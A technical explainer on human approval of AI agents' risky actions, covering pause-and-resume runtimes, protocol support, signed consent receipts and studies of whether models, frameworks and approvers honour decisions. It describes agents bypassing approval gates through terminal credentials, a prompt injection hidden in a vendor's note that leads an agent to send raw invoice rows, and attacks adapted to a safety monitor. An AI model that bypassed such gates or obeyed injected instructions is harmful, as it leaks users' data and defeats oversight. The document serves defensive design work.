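
The client and the runtime, which may be parts of the same program, have the most information about the agent's task. The runtime can also save the run during a long wait.

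A gateway applies one set of rules to many agents, but it may need to read the whole message. In an example from the current Model Context Protocol, the headers identify the tool and the body contains the arguments. A gateway could recognise `delete_bucket` from the headers, but would have to read the body to find out which bucket the call would delete.

The system of record would also receive a direct web request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. However, it may have no information about the agent's task, and it can't distinguish the agent from an employee if both use the same account.

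A gate in any of the first three places protects the bucket only if the agent can't bypass it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues give the credential only to the adapter. They point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands that can access the user's credentials, so an agent could use those credentials to bypass the gate.

A good arrangement for the staging case would have the runtime pause the agent and save the run. A gateway with the only deletion credential would then check the approval before contacting the storage service.

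### Two runtime designs

Cloudflare's workflow software lets a developer call `waitForApproval()` between two steps of a task. The software saves the completed steps, so the agent doesn't have to keep running during the wait. In one Cloudflare example, the program validates an expense, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes it. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24.

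The basic expense example processes the expense without checking whether an approval came back. Cloudflare's timeout example checks, and raises an error if there is no approval. If the wait returns nothing after seven days, as the timeout example implies, a developer who copied only the basic example could pay an expense that nobody had approved. The basic example also doesn't recheck the expense after the wait, so the developer has to add that step.

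Cloudflare uses another method when a model writes a program that calls several tools. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the software stops the program at the call that needs approval. After approval, it reruns the program from the beginning. Calls that finished during the first run return their saved results, the approved call runs, and the program continues.

A second run can produce different arguments. Suppose the program deletes log files more than 30 days old and calculates the cut-off date from the clock. If the approver takes two days to answer, the second run calculates a later date and tries to delete more files. Cloudflare's software detects the changed argument and ends the run with an error. The developer can avoid this by saving the date as a separate step so that the second run reuses the same date.

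A refusal also ends the run, but does not undo earlier actions. If the program had removed the `deployer` role before asking about the bucket, the role would stay deleted. Cloudflare offers a separate rollback, but it reverses only calls that have an undo function written by a developer. The company could reduce this problem by asking for all approvals before making any changes. Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* warns that the feature is experimental and may change.

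*Human in the Loop*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a simpler design. When a tool needs approval, the agent stops and returns an interrupt with an identifier. The company's application shows the interrupt to a person, then calls the agent again with the identifier and an answer such as "yes". If the application keeps no data between requests, it needs a session manager to save the paused run.

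LangGraph similarly requires a checkpointer, the component that saves a paused case's state. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) warns that the case can't finish without one.

In the Strands example, the person's answer contains the interrupt's identifier but no hash of the arguments. The company therefore has to protect the saved call from changes while it awaits approval. Strands also has an optional trust mode that lets a person approve a call and every later call to the same tool in that session. Developers can exclude specific tools from trust mode, and should exclude `delete_bucket`.

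### Pausing in the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Sometimes the tool's own server needs confirmation from the user. Before July 2026, a Model Context Protocol server could send the user a question while the original call stayed open, as Körbächer explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). In the current version, the server ends the call by returning a request for input. The client shows the request to the user, then sends the original call again with the answer.

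Model Context Protocol (2026) gives an example in which a server asks the user, "Delete 3 files?" and expects a yes or no. The server doesn't have to store the first call, because it puts the information it needs in a field called `requestState`, which the client sends back. In the example, the field is ordinary encoded text that decodes to a step number and three files named a, b and c. If a server used it in that form, a dishonest client could change the list of files after the user had agreed.

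Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to protect the field cryptographically if tampering could do anything worse than make the request fail. It also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a hash of the call's main arguments. With these protections, the server would reject a call to delete `reports-production` if it carried the state from a request about `reports-staging`.

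A client could still send the same approved call twice before the state expires, and the specification leaves it to servers to enforce single use where they need it. The expiry time also limits how long the approver can take. If the state expires after ten minutes and the approver answers after an hour, the server has to ask again.

When the client collects the answer itself, the server can't verify whether a person clicked "yes" or the client generated the reply. The protocol has a URL mode that sends the user to a separate page. This can avoid the problem if the server receives the decision directly from that page.

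Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents give each other tasks, can pause a task by putting it in the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The Agentic AI Foundation lists this state among those added in version 1.0. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) shows a task in this state with the message "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval."

The first agent learns from the state why the task has stopped. But the message in AGNTCY's example is plain text, with no hash or list of arguments to tie an approval to one restart. A company would have to add that information and check it before the second agent acts.

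### CHEQ and the separate confirmation server

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes making the decision on a server outside the agent's control. The system that receives the request, which the paper calls the resource server, determines whether the request needs confirmation. In the staging case, the resource server would be the storage service.

1. The agent sends the deletion request. The storage service recognises that an agent sent it, for example from the account it used, and finds that its policy requires confirmation.
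2. The service replies "202 Accepted", a standard web response meaning that it has received the request but not completed it. The reply contains three addresses, for the confirmation server, the pending request and the eventual result.
3. The agent passes the addresses to the user's application, which opens the confirmation server in a browser. The approver logs in.
4. The confirmation server fetches a signed description of the request directly from the storage service and shows it to the approver.
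5. If the approver accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the description back to the storage service. If they refuse, it reports the refusal.
6. The agent polls the result address, meaning that it checks repeatedly until the storage service has a final answer.

The description the approver reads does not pass through the agent, so a model's mistaken summary can't alter it. If the agent requested the wrong bucket, the approver would see that bucket's name. In the CHEQ draft, the resource server's policy triggers confirmation, although Sato describes it as the agent's choice.

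CHEQ is an unfinished draft that Rosenberg and colleagues last revised in October 2025, and it has since expired. It doesn't yet specify a signature format, and its refusal message carries no signed record. It also doesn't include a step for the resource server to recheck conditions between the approval and the action. Using it with the Model Context Protocol would require an extension to carry the addresses. A company could copy the sequence, but it could not assume CHEQ is a standard when buying software.

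### Do models follow the decision?

A useful test must count both refused actions that are carried out and approved actions that aren't, because a system that blocked everything would never carry out a refused action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both counts from a November study of models, agent frameworks and automated workflows.

The researchers tested the models on 100 retail customer-service cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each model worked through every case twice from the same starting data, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The researchers judged the results by the changes in the shop's records and ignored the model's own account of what it had done.

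| Model | Approved tasks completed | Refused effects that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Total | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

No software blocked refused calls in this test, so the zeros reflect only the models' behaviour. The 95% confidence interval for each model extends to 3.7%, so a company that needs every refusal to be obeyed should still enforce refusals in software.

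The seven tasks were incomplete for different reasons. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first of two approved orders, then asked again about the second. In another, it disclosed a price difference and asked the customer to confirm, which may have been right.

Deng and colleagues ran 3,300 approved tasks with several versions of the prompt, and 68 remained unfinished. Restating the exact approved action raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 of 150 to all 150 on a matched set. But the gain came from only three tasks, and the change didn't clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5.

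### Approved actions that never ran

Deng and colleagues then kept the proposed calls and decisions the same to test whether frameworks would lose them. CrewAI 1.15.37 failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, although all 672 refusals worked. When a pause occurred where parallel branches rejoined, or at a step that chose the next branch, CrewAI saved the approval but did not schedule the approved action again.

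These runs repeated 42 proposals under different conditions, so the result doesn't mean that CrewAI loses half of all approvals in ordinary use. After the researchers fixed the scheduling in a copy of the source code, all 672 approved effects occurred. It is unclear whether CrewAI has adopted a similar fix.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) 2.14.0 failed to carry out one of two approved actions when the application returned both approvals in one combined reply. Each of three test tasks asked for two cancellations, and ADK carried out only one of them in every task with all three models. It carried out both when the application sent the replies separately, so a company using this version should avoid combined replies until its own tests show that a later release has fixed the fault.

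Failing to carry out an approved action can be as harmful as taking an unauthorised one. If an administrator approves the removal of a stolen credential and the framework drops the request, the credential keeps working while the administrator believes it is gone.

### An approved transfer after its condition had lapsed

Deng and colleagues tested another agent framework, Agno 3.1.12, with bank transfers that an approver had allowed only if the account kept a minimum reserve. Before Agno resumed, another authorised payment left too little in the account to make the transfer and keep the reserve, but Agno still carried out the transfer.

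Suppose an account holds $1,000 and must keep at least $400. An approver allows a $500 transfer, which would leave $500. If a $300 payment goes through before the transfer, the account holds $700, and the transfer would leave only $200. The amount and recipient have not changed, so a hash of the arguments would still match. The platform has to read the balance again to discover that the transfer would now break the $400 minimum.

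Agno executed the transfer in all four approved test cases with each of the three models. In a related test, a person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one in the message that resumed the run. Agno executed the original transfer before processing the message, again in all four approved cases with each model. The researchers had to adjust the procedure to get DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 to the approval stage, so the tests differed across models.

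To prevent the first fault, the platform should check the reserve immediately before the transfer. Another payment could still arrive between the two, so the bank's system should perform the check and the transfer as one operation. To prevent the second fault, the platform should process a withdrawal before it resumes any pending action.

### Workflows that acted after a refusal

A developer can also connect the refusal to the wrong step. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that automates tasks across services. They selected 100 workflows with approval steps and ran them in n8n 2.43.5, intercepting outside requests so that the runs had no real effects. They could compare approval and refusal in 59 of the workflows.

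Four of the 59 carried out the protected action after a refusal. Three didn't check the decision and went on to send a customer response, queue a video for creation or publish a social media post. The fourth followed its refusal branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Replacing the word with "Pending" fixed it.

All four workflows contained an approval step, so a check that only looked for one would have passed them. The faults were in the logic of the public workflows, and upgrading n8n would not necessarily fix them.

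Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose problems, so their figures don't estimate how often approvals fail in ordinary businesses. The figures apply to the versions tested, and the repairs are the researchers' own, not confirmed vendor releases. A company can run the same kind of paired test on its own system. It requests the deletion of a disposable storage bucket twice from the same starting state, approving one request and refusing the other. The storage service's records should show one deletion after the approval and none after the refusal.

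## What does the approver see, and what proves that consent was given?

A platform that doesn't know what a bucket is still has to show an approver the request to delete one. It can show the raw arguments of the call or a summary that someone else wrote:

| Raw arguments | Summary |
|---|---|
| `{"bucket": "reports-staging", "object_count": 41200, "soft_delete_days": 7}` | Delete the unused staging bucket |

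The arguments are exact, but an approver may not know that `soft_delete_days` is how long the deletion can be undone. The summary is easier to read but may not match the call. Its word "unused" appears nowhere in the arguments, and the same summary could accompany a call that deletes `reports-production`.

The storage team can avoid most of this by writing a template, such as "Delete the bucket [bucket] and its [object_count] objects. You can restore them for [soft_delete_days] days." The platform fills in the blanks from the mandate without having to interpret them. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification for proof of approval, requires signing software to build the display from the exact action the approver signs, never from a separate description. For high-value actions, the company also has to register the template with its approval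 rules, so the approver's signature covers the wording too.

An accurate template can still leave out something important. If the storage team forgot a blank for `dependants`, the approver would not see that a production report reads the bucket. The platform can reduce this risk by listing any unused fields below the template.

Schrock's format has an optional field where the agent can explain, in up to 280 characters, why it is asking for approval. The screen must show this explanation as plain text and label it as an unverified claim, because an agent can write "The owner has confirmed that nobody uses this bucket" without checking, and an attacker who had influenced the agent would have good reason to make it write that. The draft also forbids approval rules that relax a check because of the explanation. If two people have to approve, both must receive the same explanation, since a dishonest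 platform could otherwise give each of them the version most likely to persuade them.

### Binding the display to the action

In AP2's example of a purchase, the agent sends the user's device a request with two separate objects. One contains the text for the confirmation screen, and the other contains the mandates to sign. A similar request for a deletion could go wrong like this:

| | Display data | Mandate |
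|---|---|---|
| AP2's purchase | One adult Holland Lop rabbit, "USD 150.00" | The merchant's signed checkout, and an amount of 15000 |
| A faulty deletion request | Delete `reports-staging` | `"bucket": "reports-production"` |

The two amounts in the purchase are equal, because the mandate gives the amount in cents. In the deletion, the approver would read the name of one bucket but sign a mandate to delete a different one.

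A signature covering both objects would tie them to the same decision, so an auditor could discover the mismatch, but only after the production bucket had been deleted. To prevent the deletion, the device has to compare the objects before showing them, or generate the display from the mandate. Generating the display is simpler for a general platform because a comparison needs code for each domain. Even in AP2's example, the software has to interpret 15000 as $150.00.

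The display also has to be based on correct facts. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds mandates to a protocol for online shopping, requires the shopping platform to check the merchant's signature on the checkout before showing it to the user. An approval page could make the same check if the storage service signed the bucket's name and inventory. CHEQ's confirmation server has a similar safeguard because it gets the description directly from the storage service.

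For the most serious actions, Schrock requires a second display that the operator of the approval system did not write. For example, the storage service might send the bucket's name to the approver's phone, so that a faulty approval page alone could not mislead the approver.

### Who signs, and whom the verifier must trust

AP2's glossary defines the trusted surface as "a secure, non-agentic interface". A phone app with fixed code could qualify, but a chat window where the model writes the text could not. A web page is also unsuitable if the agent can control the approver's browser, because the agent could press the approval button itself.

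The verifier never sees this screen, so it needs a reason to believe that a signed mandate came from a person's decision. AP2 offers two trust models.

In the first, an outside issuer gives the approver a digital credential. For the staging case, the company's identity team could issue one to a wallet app on the approver's phone. The agent sends the mandate to the wallet, which displays it, asks for consent and signs it with a key tied to the credential. The verifier has to trust the identity team to issue credentials only to wallets that ask before signing, but it doesn't need a separate arrangement with each agent's supplier.

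In the second, the verifier trusts the agent's provider. The provider displays the mandate on its trusted surface and signs it with its own key once the person agrees. This is easier to set up because nobody needs a credential in advance, but a company that uses agents from six providers has to trust all six. AP2 requires each provider to keep the key out of the agent's reach and to prevent the agent from using it without the trusted surface.

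| | Credential from an issuer | Trusted agent provider |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the signing key | The approver's wallet | The agent's provider |
| Whom the verifier trusts | The issuer | Every provider it accepts |
| What a thief could do with the key | Sign as one approver | Sign for any of the provider's users |

The choice matters most when an approver denies having agreed. A provider's signature can't settle that dispute, because the provider could have produced it without the approver. In UCP's version of the second model, the merchant trusts that the platform's signature implies consent. Schrock's draft is stricter. It treats keys that an approval system's operator holds for its users as a legacy arrangement, and advises verifiers to read signatures made with them as the operator's assertion. A company could reasonably accept the operator's signature for a test bucket and require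 the approver's own key for production data.

AP2 mentions passkeys, the keys that many phones and laptops use for logging in, as a possible third approach. Schrock recommends a method based on WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. The website sends the device a hash of the request to sign, instead of the random number it would send for an ordinary login. The device asks for a fingerprint or PIN, then signs the hash with a private key that stays on the device. However, the fingerprint prompt usually names the website and not the bucket, so the approver still relies on the page behind the prompt to show what they are approving.

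### The verifier's receipt

Under AP2, the verifier returns a signed receipt for each mandate, whether accepted or rejected. The receipt identifies the verifier, gives a result of "success" or "error", and includes a hash of the mandate, plus an error code if the mandate was rejected. After a success, the agent stores the receipt with the open and closed mandates, so the operations team can later show that the verifier accepted the mandate even if the verifier's logs are lost.

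"Success" here means that the verifier accepted the mandate. The bucket may still exist, because the connection to the storage service could fail afterward, so the storage team should issue another signed record once the service replies. AP2 doesn't require a time field, but it allows extra fields, so the team should also add the time.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires software to prevent the agent's language model from altering receipts. An agent is allowed to reuse its authority after a rejection, so a model that could change a success receipt into a rejection might be able to make a second purchase under the same open mandate.

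### Consent evidence for one deletion

Consent evidence means the records from which others can check who approved what, when and under which rule. Suppose an approver agrees to delete `reports-staging` at 14:06 on 7 October. The evidence begins with an exact description of the action. This one follows Schrock's format, with some fields left out:

```json
{
  "action_type": "storage.bucket.delete",
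  "target": { "system": "storage.example.com",
              "resource": "reports-staging" },
  "parameters": { "object_count": 41200,
                  "inventory_sha256": "(hash of objects and versions)" },
  "initiator": "agent:operations-7",
  "policy_id": "storage-deletions@v4"
}
```

The platform converts this description to canonical JSON, which sorts the fields and removes optional spaces, and then hashes it with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Without the conversion, the hash would change if another program stored the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, even though the action was the same. UCP requires canonical JSON for mandates, which people may check months later, after several systems have rewritten the file. It doesn't require it for ordinary requests between servers, which the recipient checks immediately.

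Software that uses canonical JSON must handle malformed input strictly. If a request contains the field `bucket` twice, first with `reports-staging` and then with `reports-production`, the approval page might read the first value and the storage service the second. Schrock therefore requires software to reject duplicate fields.

The platform puts the action's hash into a second record, which describes the approval:

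```json
{
  "action_hash": "(SHA-256 of the action above)",
  "policy_id": "storage-deletions@v4",
  "policy_hash": "(SHA-256 of version 4 of the rules)",
  "audience": "https://gate.example.com",
  "approver": "approver:0417",
  "nonce": "(at least 128 random bits)",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T14:15:00Z"
}
```

The `policy_hash` identifies the exact rules that required the approval, and `audience` identifies the gate that may accept it. The nonce is a random value that makes each approval unique. The approver's device signs a hash of the whole record, so the signature covers all these fields as well as the action.

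After checking the signature, the gate marks the approval as used and carries out the deletion. Schrock's final receipt contains the action, the signed record, the signature, the time of use and proof that the receipt is in a log. The log's operator has signed a summary of all the entries, which makes it harder to remove the receipt unnoticed. The receipt doesn't show that the deletion succeeded, so the storage team should keep the storage service's reply with it.

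The approver signs refusals too. An auditor can therefore distinguish a refusal from a request that nobody answered.

Companies can use the format as a detailed model to learn from, but it isn't an established standard. It is an individual draft by an employee of EMILIA Protocol, a company that makes approval software, and no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted it. Version 12, the latest found, is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. Schrock reports that an outside program passed 164 test cases in July, but those tests don't cover the current version. The format for checking an approval before the action has only one verifier, which the vendor tested with 27 cases of its own.

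### What happens if somebody changes the request

Suppose the agent presents the approval with a call to delete `reports-production`. The gate builds a description from that call and hashes it. The hash differs from the signed `action_hash`, so the gate blocks the call. It would also block the call if only the object count had changed, from 41,200 to 41,201.

An attacker who could edit the stored approval might replace the old hash with the new one. The hashes would then match, but the approver's signature would fail verification because it covers the old hash. The attacker would need the approver's private key to sign the new hash.

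Other changes fail at different checks:

| Change | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The agent presents the approval again at 14:10 | Single use |
| The agent first presents it at 14:20 | Expiry |
| The agent presents it to another company's gate | Audience |
| The storage team adopts version 5 of the rules at 14:05 | Policy hash |
| The agent enters its own identifier as the approver | Separation of requester and approver |

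Under Schrock's draft, the gate rejects an approval if the rules have changed since the approver signed it. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues instead keeps applying the rules that were in force when the request started. Schrock's approach is safer when a company tightens its rules after an accident, but even correcting a typo would change the hash and invalidate every pending approval.

The draft also uses a single 15-minute window for both the decision and the action. An approver who first opened this request at 14:20 would need a new request. The platform can avoid most such cases by creating the approval record when the approver opens the request, so that the window does not run out before then.

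The gate, like an evaluator, needs a third result for when it can't complete a check, for example because the list of approvers' keys is offline. Schrock calls this result "indeterminate".

Ensuring that each approval works only once still requires a database that all the gates share. Schrock claimed in the July version of the draft that each approval worked only once "globally", but in the August version limited this claim to gates that share the same records.

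### What other methods leave for an auditor

Most companies already have some record of approvals. An auditor who investigates the deletion in 2028 would find different evidence depending on the method:

| Method | What it leaves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | "0417 approved request 881 at 14:06" | Protection from anyone who can edit the log |
| OAuth step-up authentication | A record that 0417 logged in again at 14:05 | The action that 0417 approved |
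| Backchannel authentication | A record that 0417 accepted a prompt on a phone | The approver's signature over the exact action |
| Signed receipt | The approver's signature over the action, rules and time window | Proof that the approver understood the request |

An application log is easy to set up and may be enough to settle disputes inside a company, particularly if it records the full arguments and neither the agent nor the approvers can change it. An outside auditor, however, has to trust whoever runs the log. Some logs protect their entries with a secret key, but the auditor would need the same key to check them, and anyone who has the key can also forge entries.

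OAuth step-up authentication, defined in RFC 9470, lets a service demand a more recent or stronger login. The storage service could reject the deletion because the approver last logged in yesterday, and the approver would then log in with a fingerprint to get a new access token. This protects against a stolen session. But a login at 14:05 doesn't show which of the two buckets the approver agreed to delete, and Schrock points out that step-up leaves no lasting, portable record of an approval.

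Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, lets an application ask an identity provider to prompt the approver on another device, such as a phone. If the approver accepts, the application receives tokens. The application can add a short message, such as "Delete reports-staging", to help the approver recognise the request. If the identity provider kept the message, the auditor could learn more from this than from step-up. But a short message doesn't identify 41,200 objects and their versions, and the tokens normally show who logged in but not which bucket the person agreed to delete.

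A company can narrow this gap by combining CIBA with a Rich Authorization Request, whose structured fields can identify the bucket. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes a more direct method, in which the service that receives a request requires approval for that specific operation. The paper is a draft from May 2026 that expires in November. With either method, the auditor may still have to rely on the records of the server that issued the tokens.

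Any of these records may omit the approver's reasons. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) observe in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* that audit logs may show an event but not why a person approved it. Their draft protocol can record a person's edits to an agent's proposal and the reason for them. A storage team could add a similar field for reasons, but it would be much more useful if approvers wrote specific entries such as "monthly revenue report moved on 6 October" rather than just "OK".

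### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid approver signature on the staging deletion shows that somebody signed a particular record with a particular key. Several other conclusions that people might draw from it need further evidence.

A compromised approval page could show `reports-staging` while the device signs a request for `reports-production`. In July, Schrock wrote that the receipt would make such a mismatch provable afterwards. In the August draft, he withdrew that claim for the basic receipt, which records the signed action but not what the screen showed. The draft now lets a company require the signed record to include a hash of the display, along with evidence from trusted software that the displayed text matches the action. These additions can expose a mismatched description, but they can't prove that the same words appeared on the physical screen.

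A signature doesn't show that the approver understood the request, because it looks the same whether they spent ten minutes checking the access logs or two seconds pressing a button. A record of how long the request was open gives a little more information, but the approver may not have been reading it during that time. Experiments on how people respond to different displays are better evidence about understanding.

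**Proving consent requires showing that the key belonged to the named person.** The evidence identifies `approver:0417`, and a separate directory links that identifier and its key to an employee. If the operator of the approval system controls the directory, it can register its own key under the employee's name and produce approvals that pass every check. Schrock requires the organisation to control the directory, or a second party to sign each new entry. One employee with two registered identities could also satisfy a two-person approval rule alone.

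An approver's signature doesn't by itself prove when a record was signed. A thief who steals the approver's key in November can sign a record dated 7 October, and the signature will look like one made in October. To verify the date, an auditor needs a timestamp from an independent party or a copy of the log that somebody outside the company saved in October.

Valid signatures don't prove that the action was wise, because an approver can knowingly sign a deletion based on wrong facts. If an annual tax report also depends on `reports-staging` and the 90-day search missed it, the report will fail in January even though every signature is valid.

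The evidence is still useful when an approval turns out to be a mistake. If the signed record lists no dependants, the storage team knows to improve its search for them. If the record lists the tax report, the team should find out whether the screen displayed it and why the approver accepted the request.

### Keeping private information out of the evidence

Consent evidence can reveal a lot about a company. File names in an inventory may contain customers' names, and a permissions request shows who has access to what. Schrock warns that an agent's explanation can put details of its task or pieces of its instructions into a record that people keep for years and copy between organisations. The draft recommends, where possible, identifying the rule that triggered the request instead of using free text.

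A hash hides a value only if the value is hard to guess. If a permissions request contains the hash of a six-digit employee number, a laptop can hash all million possible numbers within seconds and find the match. The identity team should add a long random value, called a salt, to the number before hashing it. An auditor who receives the number and the salt can then verify the hash, but someone who sees only the hash can't recover the number in practice. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* similarly notes that the hash linking an AP2 payment to its checkout depends on contents that outsiders can't predict.

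Salts also help with later deletion. If the company destroys the employee number and its salt, the signature on the remaining record is still valid, but nobody can use the hash to identify the employee. Logs that can't be changed should contain only such hashes, with personal details in a separate store that permits deletion.

Agents that use AP2 have to hide any approved shops that a purchase doesn't involve, and the trusted surface can add decoy hashes, which match no real value. Without decoys, a shop could count the hashes and learn how many other shops the user had approved. A company could use the same method to show a supplier one approved bucket without revealing how many others the agent may delete, but the approver needs to see everything before signing.

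### Keeping the evidence usable for years

Retention periods depend on the law and the type of action. *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026) gives examples of five years under DORA, the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, and six under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. These are a vendor's figures and may not apply to a storage deletion, so the company's lawyers should set the period.

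Signature methods can weaken over such periods because computers and attacks improve. The usual remedy is to add an independent timestamp, made with a stronger method, while the old signature is still secure. If the company waits until attackers can forge the old signatures, a new timestamp won't show which ones are genuine.

The company also has to keep the records an auditor needs to interpret the hashes. In 2031, the auditor won't be able to use the `policy_hash` if nobody has kept version 4 of the deletion rules. The auditor will also need the display template, the approver's public key, and the directory entry showing who held that key in October 2026. If the storage team deletes the inventory, the auditor can confirm that the approver agreed to a specific list of objects but can't find out what was on it.

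These files should be in an account that the agent can't change. The evidence for retiring the staging environment would be lost if the team stored it in `reports-staging` or any other bucket that the cleanup deletes.

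## Do approvers catch the bad actions?

A valid signature can't show whether the approver would have noticed a bad request. Researchers can test this by mixing bad requests with good ones and counting how many of each kind people approve. In one 2026 experiment, people using the best display caught about three in four bad requests. In another, people clicking through ordinary prompts caught about one in seven.

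### A forbidden result from permitted steps

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent then goes wrong like this:

1. It reads the invoices, as the task requires.
2. It reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
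3. It asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

A gate that checks only the pending call would detect no problem, because the email tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. But the file contains rows that the user had told the agent not to send, and an approver who sees only "Send report.csv to the auditor" can't know this.

The researchers' software, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, reveals the problem by tracking where each file came from. When the agent writes a file, the ledger gives it the origins of everything the agent used to make it. If the agent used both the invoice rows and the vendor's note, then:

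**origins(report.csv) ⊇ origins(invoice rows) ∪ origins(vendor's note)**

The file's origins include all the origins of both inputs. The list may be too long, since the agent may have copied nothing from the note, but it won't omit a sensitive source.

The ledger checks how the agent produced the file against the user's instruction. It takes this history from recorded tool calls and ignores the agent's own account. Checking only where the data came from would be too crude, because proper summary totals also come from the raw rows.

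The approver sees the user's original restriction, the pending email and the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The display links to the recorded steps behind that sentence but does not label the email a violation, so the approver still has to compare the email with the restriction. A mandate type for sending files could include a required field for the file's origins, because limits on the recipient and file name would not stop this email.

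### Four displays and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, which made 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
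| Conventional prompt with a short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| User's instruction and a chronological log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Participants approved 37 fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and 27 fewer with the chronological log. The ledger differs from the log in how it organises the facts, and the evidence that this helps is weaker.

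Participants using the ledger approved ten fewer unsafe requests than those using the log. Only 20 people used each display, and each judged six unsafe requests, so two careless participants in the log group could account for the whole gap. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes zero. The ledger may well be better than a log, but this experiment is too small to establish it. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance.

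Giving approvers better information also had drawbacks. With the ledger, people refused 17 of 120 benign requests, compared with 10 with the conventional prompt, and took about twice as long to decide. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0. People decided slightly faster with the ledger than with the log, probably because they didn't have to find the relevant steps themselves.

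The ledger did not help participants catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others, and that a small diagram might work better.

### What the monitor caught without a person

In the experiment, every statement on the ledger was correct. In practice, software has to detect a violation before describing it, so the researchers tested their monitor separately on 120 scripted points where an agent was about to break the user's instruction. The monitor raised an alert at 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for the other six. When the researchers removed the links between files, the monitor caught 48 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69.

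The monitor also served as a gate, blocking every action it marked as an alert or an unknown. Without the gate, an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, caused unauthorised effects in 52 of 120 runs under attack (43.3%). With the gate, that fell to 6 (5.0%). For a second agent, running on Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120, because the gate blocked some harmless actions.

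The gate blocks more legitimate work when its records are incomplete. When the researchers withheld some of the tool history, the gate blocked so many unknown cases that the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. An agent that does part of its work in a script the recorder can't see would leave a similar gap in the records. Attacks adapted to the monitor doubled the Llama agent's unauthorised effects, from 6 to 12.

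False alerts would be a bigger problem in ordinary work than in the test, where half the points were violations and 107 of 112 alerts were correct. Suppose only one action in 200 is a violation and the monitor's error rates stay the same. In 10,000 actions, it would flag about 45 of the 50 violations, but also about 415 harmless actions. Only about one alert in ten would be correct, and an approver who received them all could soon learn to dismiss them.

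### How often people accept prompts at work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in real use, users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%, but reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

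They may, but the acceptance rate can't show it. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 50 of them bad, and the approver never refuses a good one:

| Approver | Bad requests accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad request | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches half | 25 | 99.75% |
| Reads nothing | 50 | 100% |

The approval rates of the perfect approver and the one who reads nothing differ by half a percentage point. Both rates are above 97%, so under these assumptions Anthropic's users refused more requests than a perfect approver would have. The approval rate depends mainly on how many requests deserve refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which examines every request it receives, also approves about 99% of them.

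The rejected plans don't show whether approvers catch bad actions either. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while they have little reason to disagree with a command to run a project's tests.

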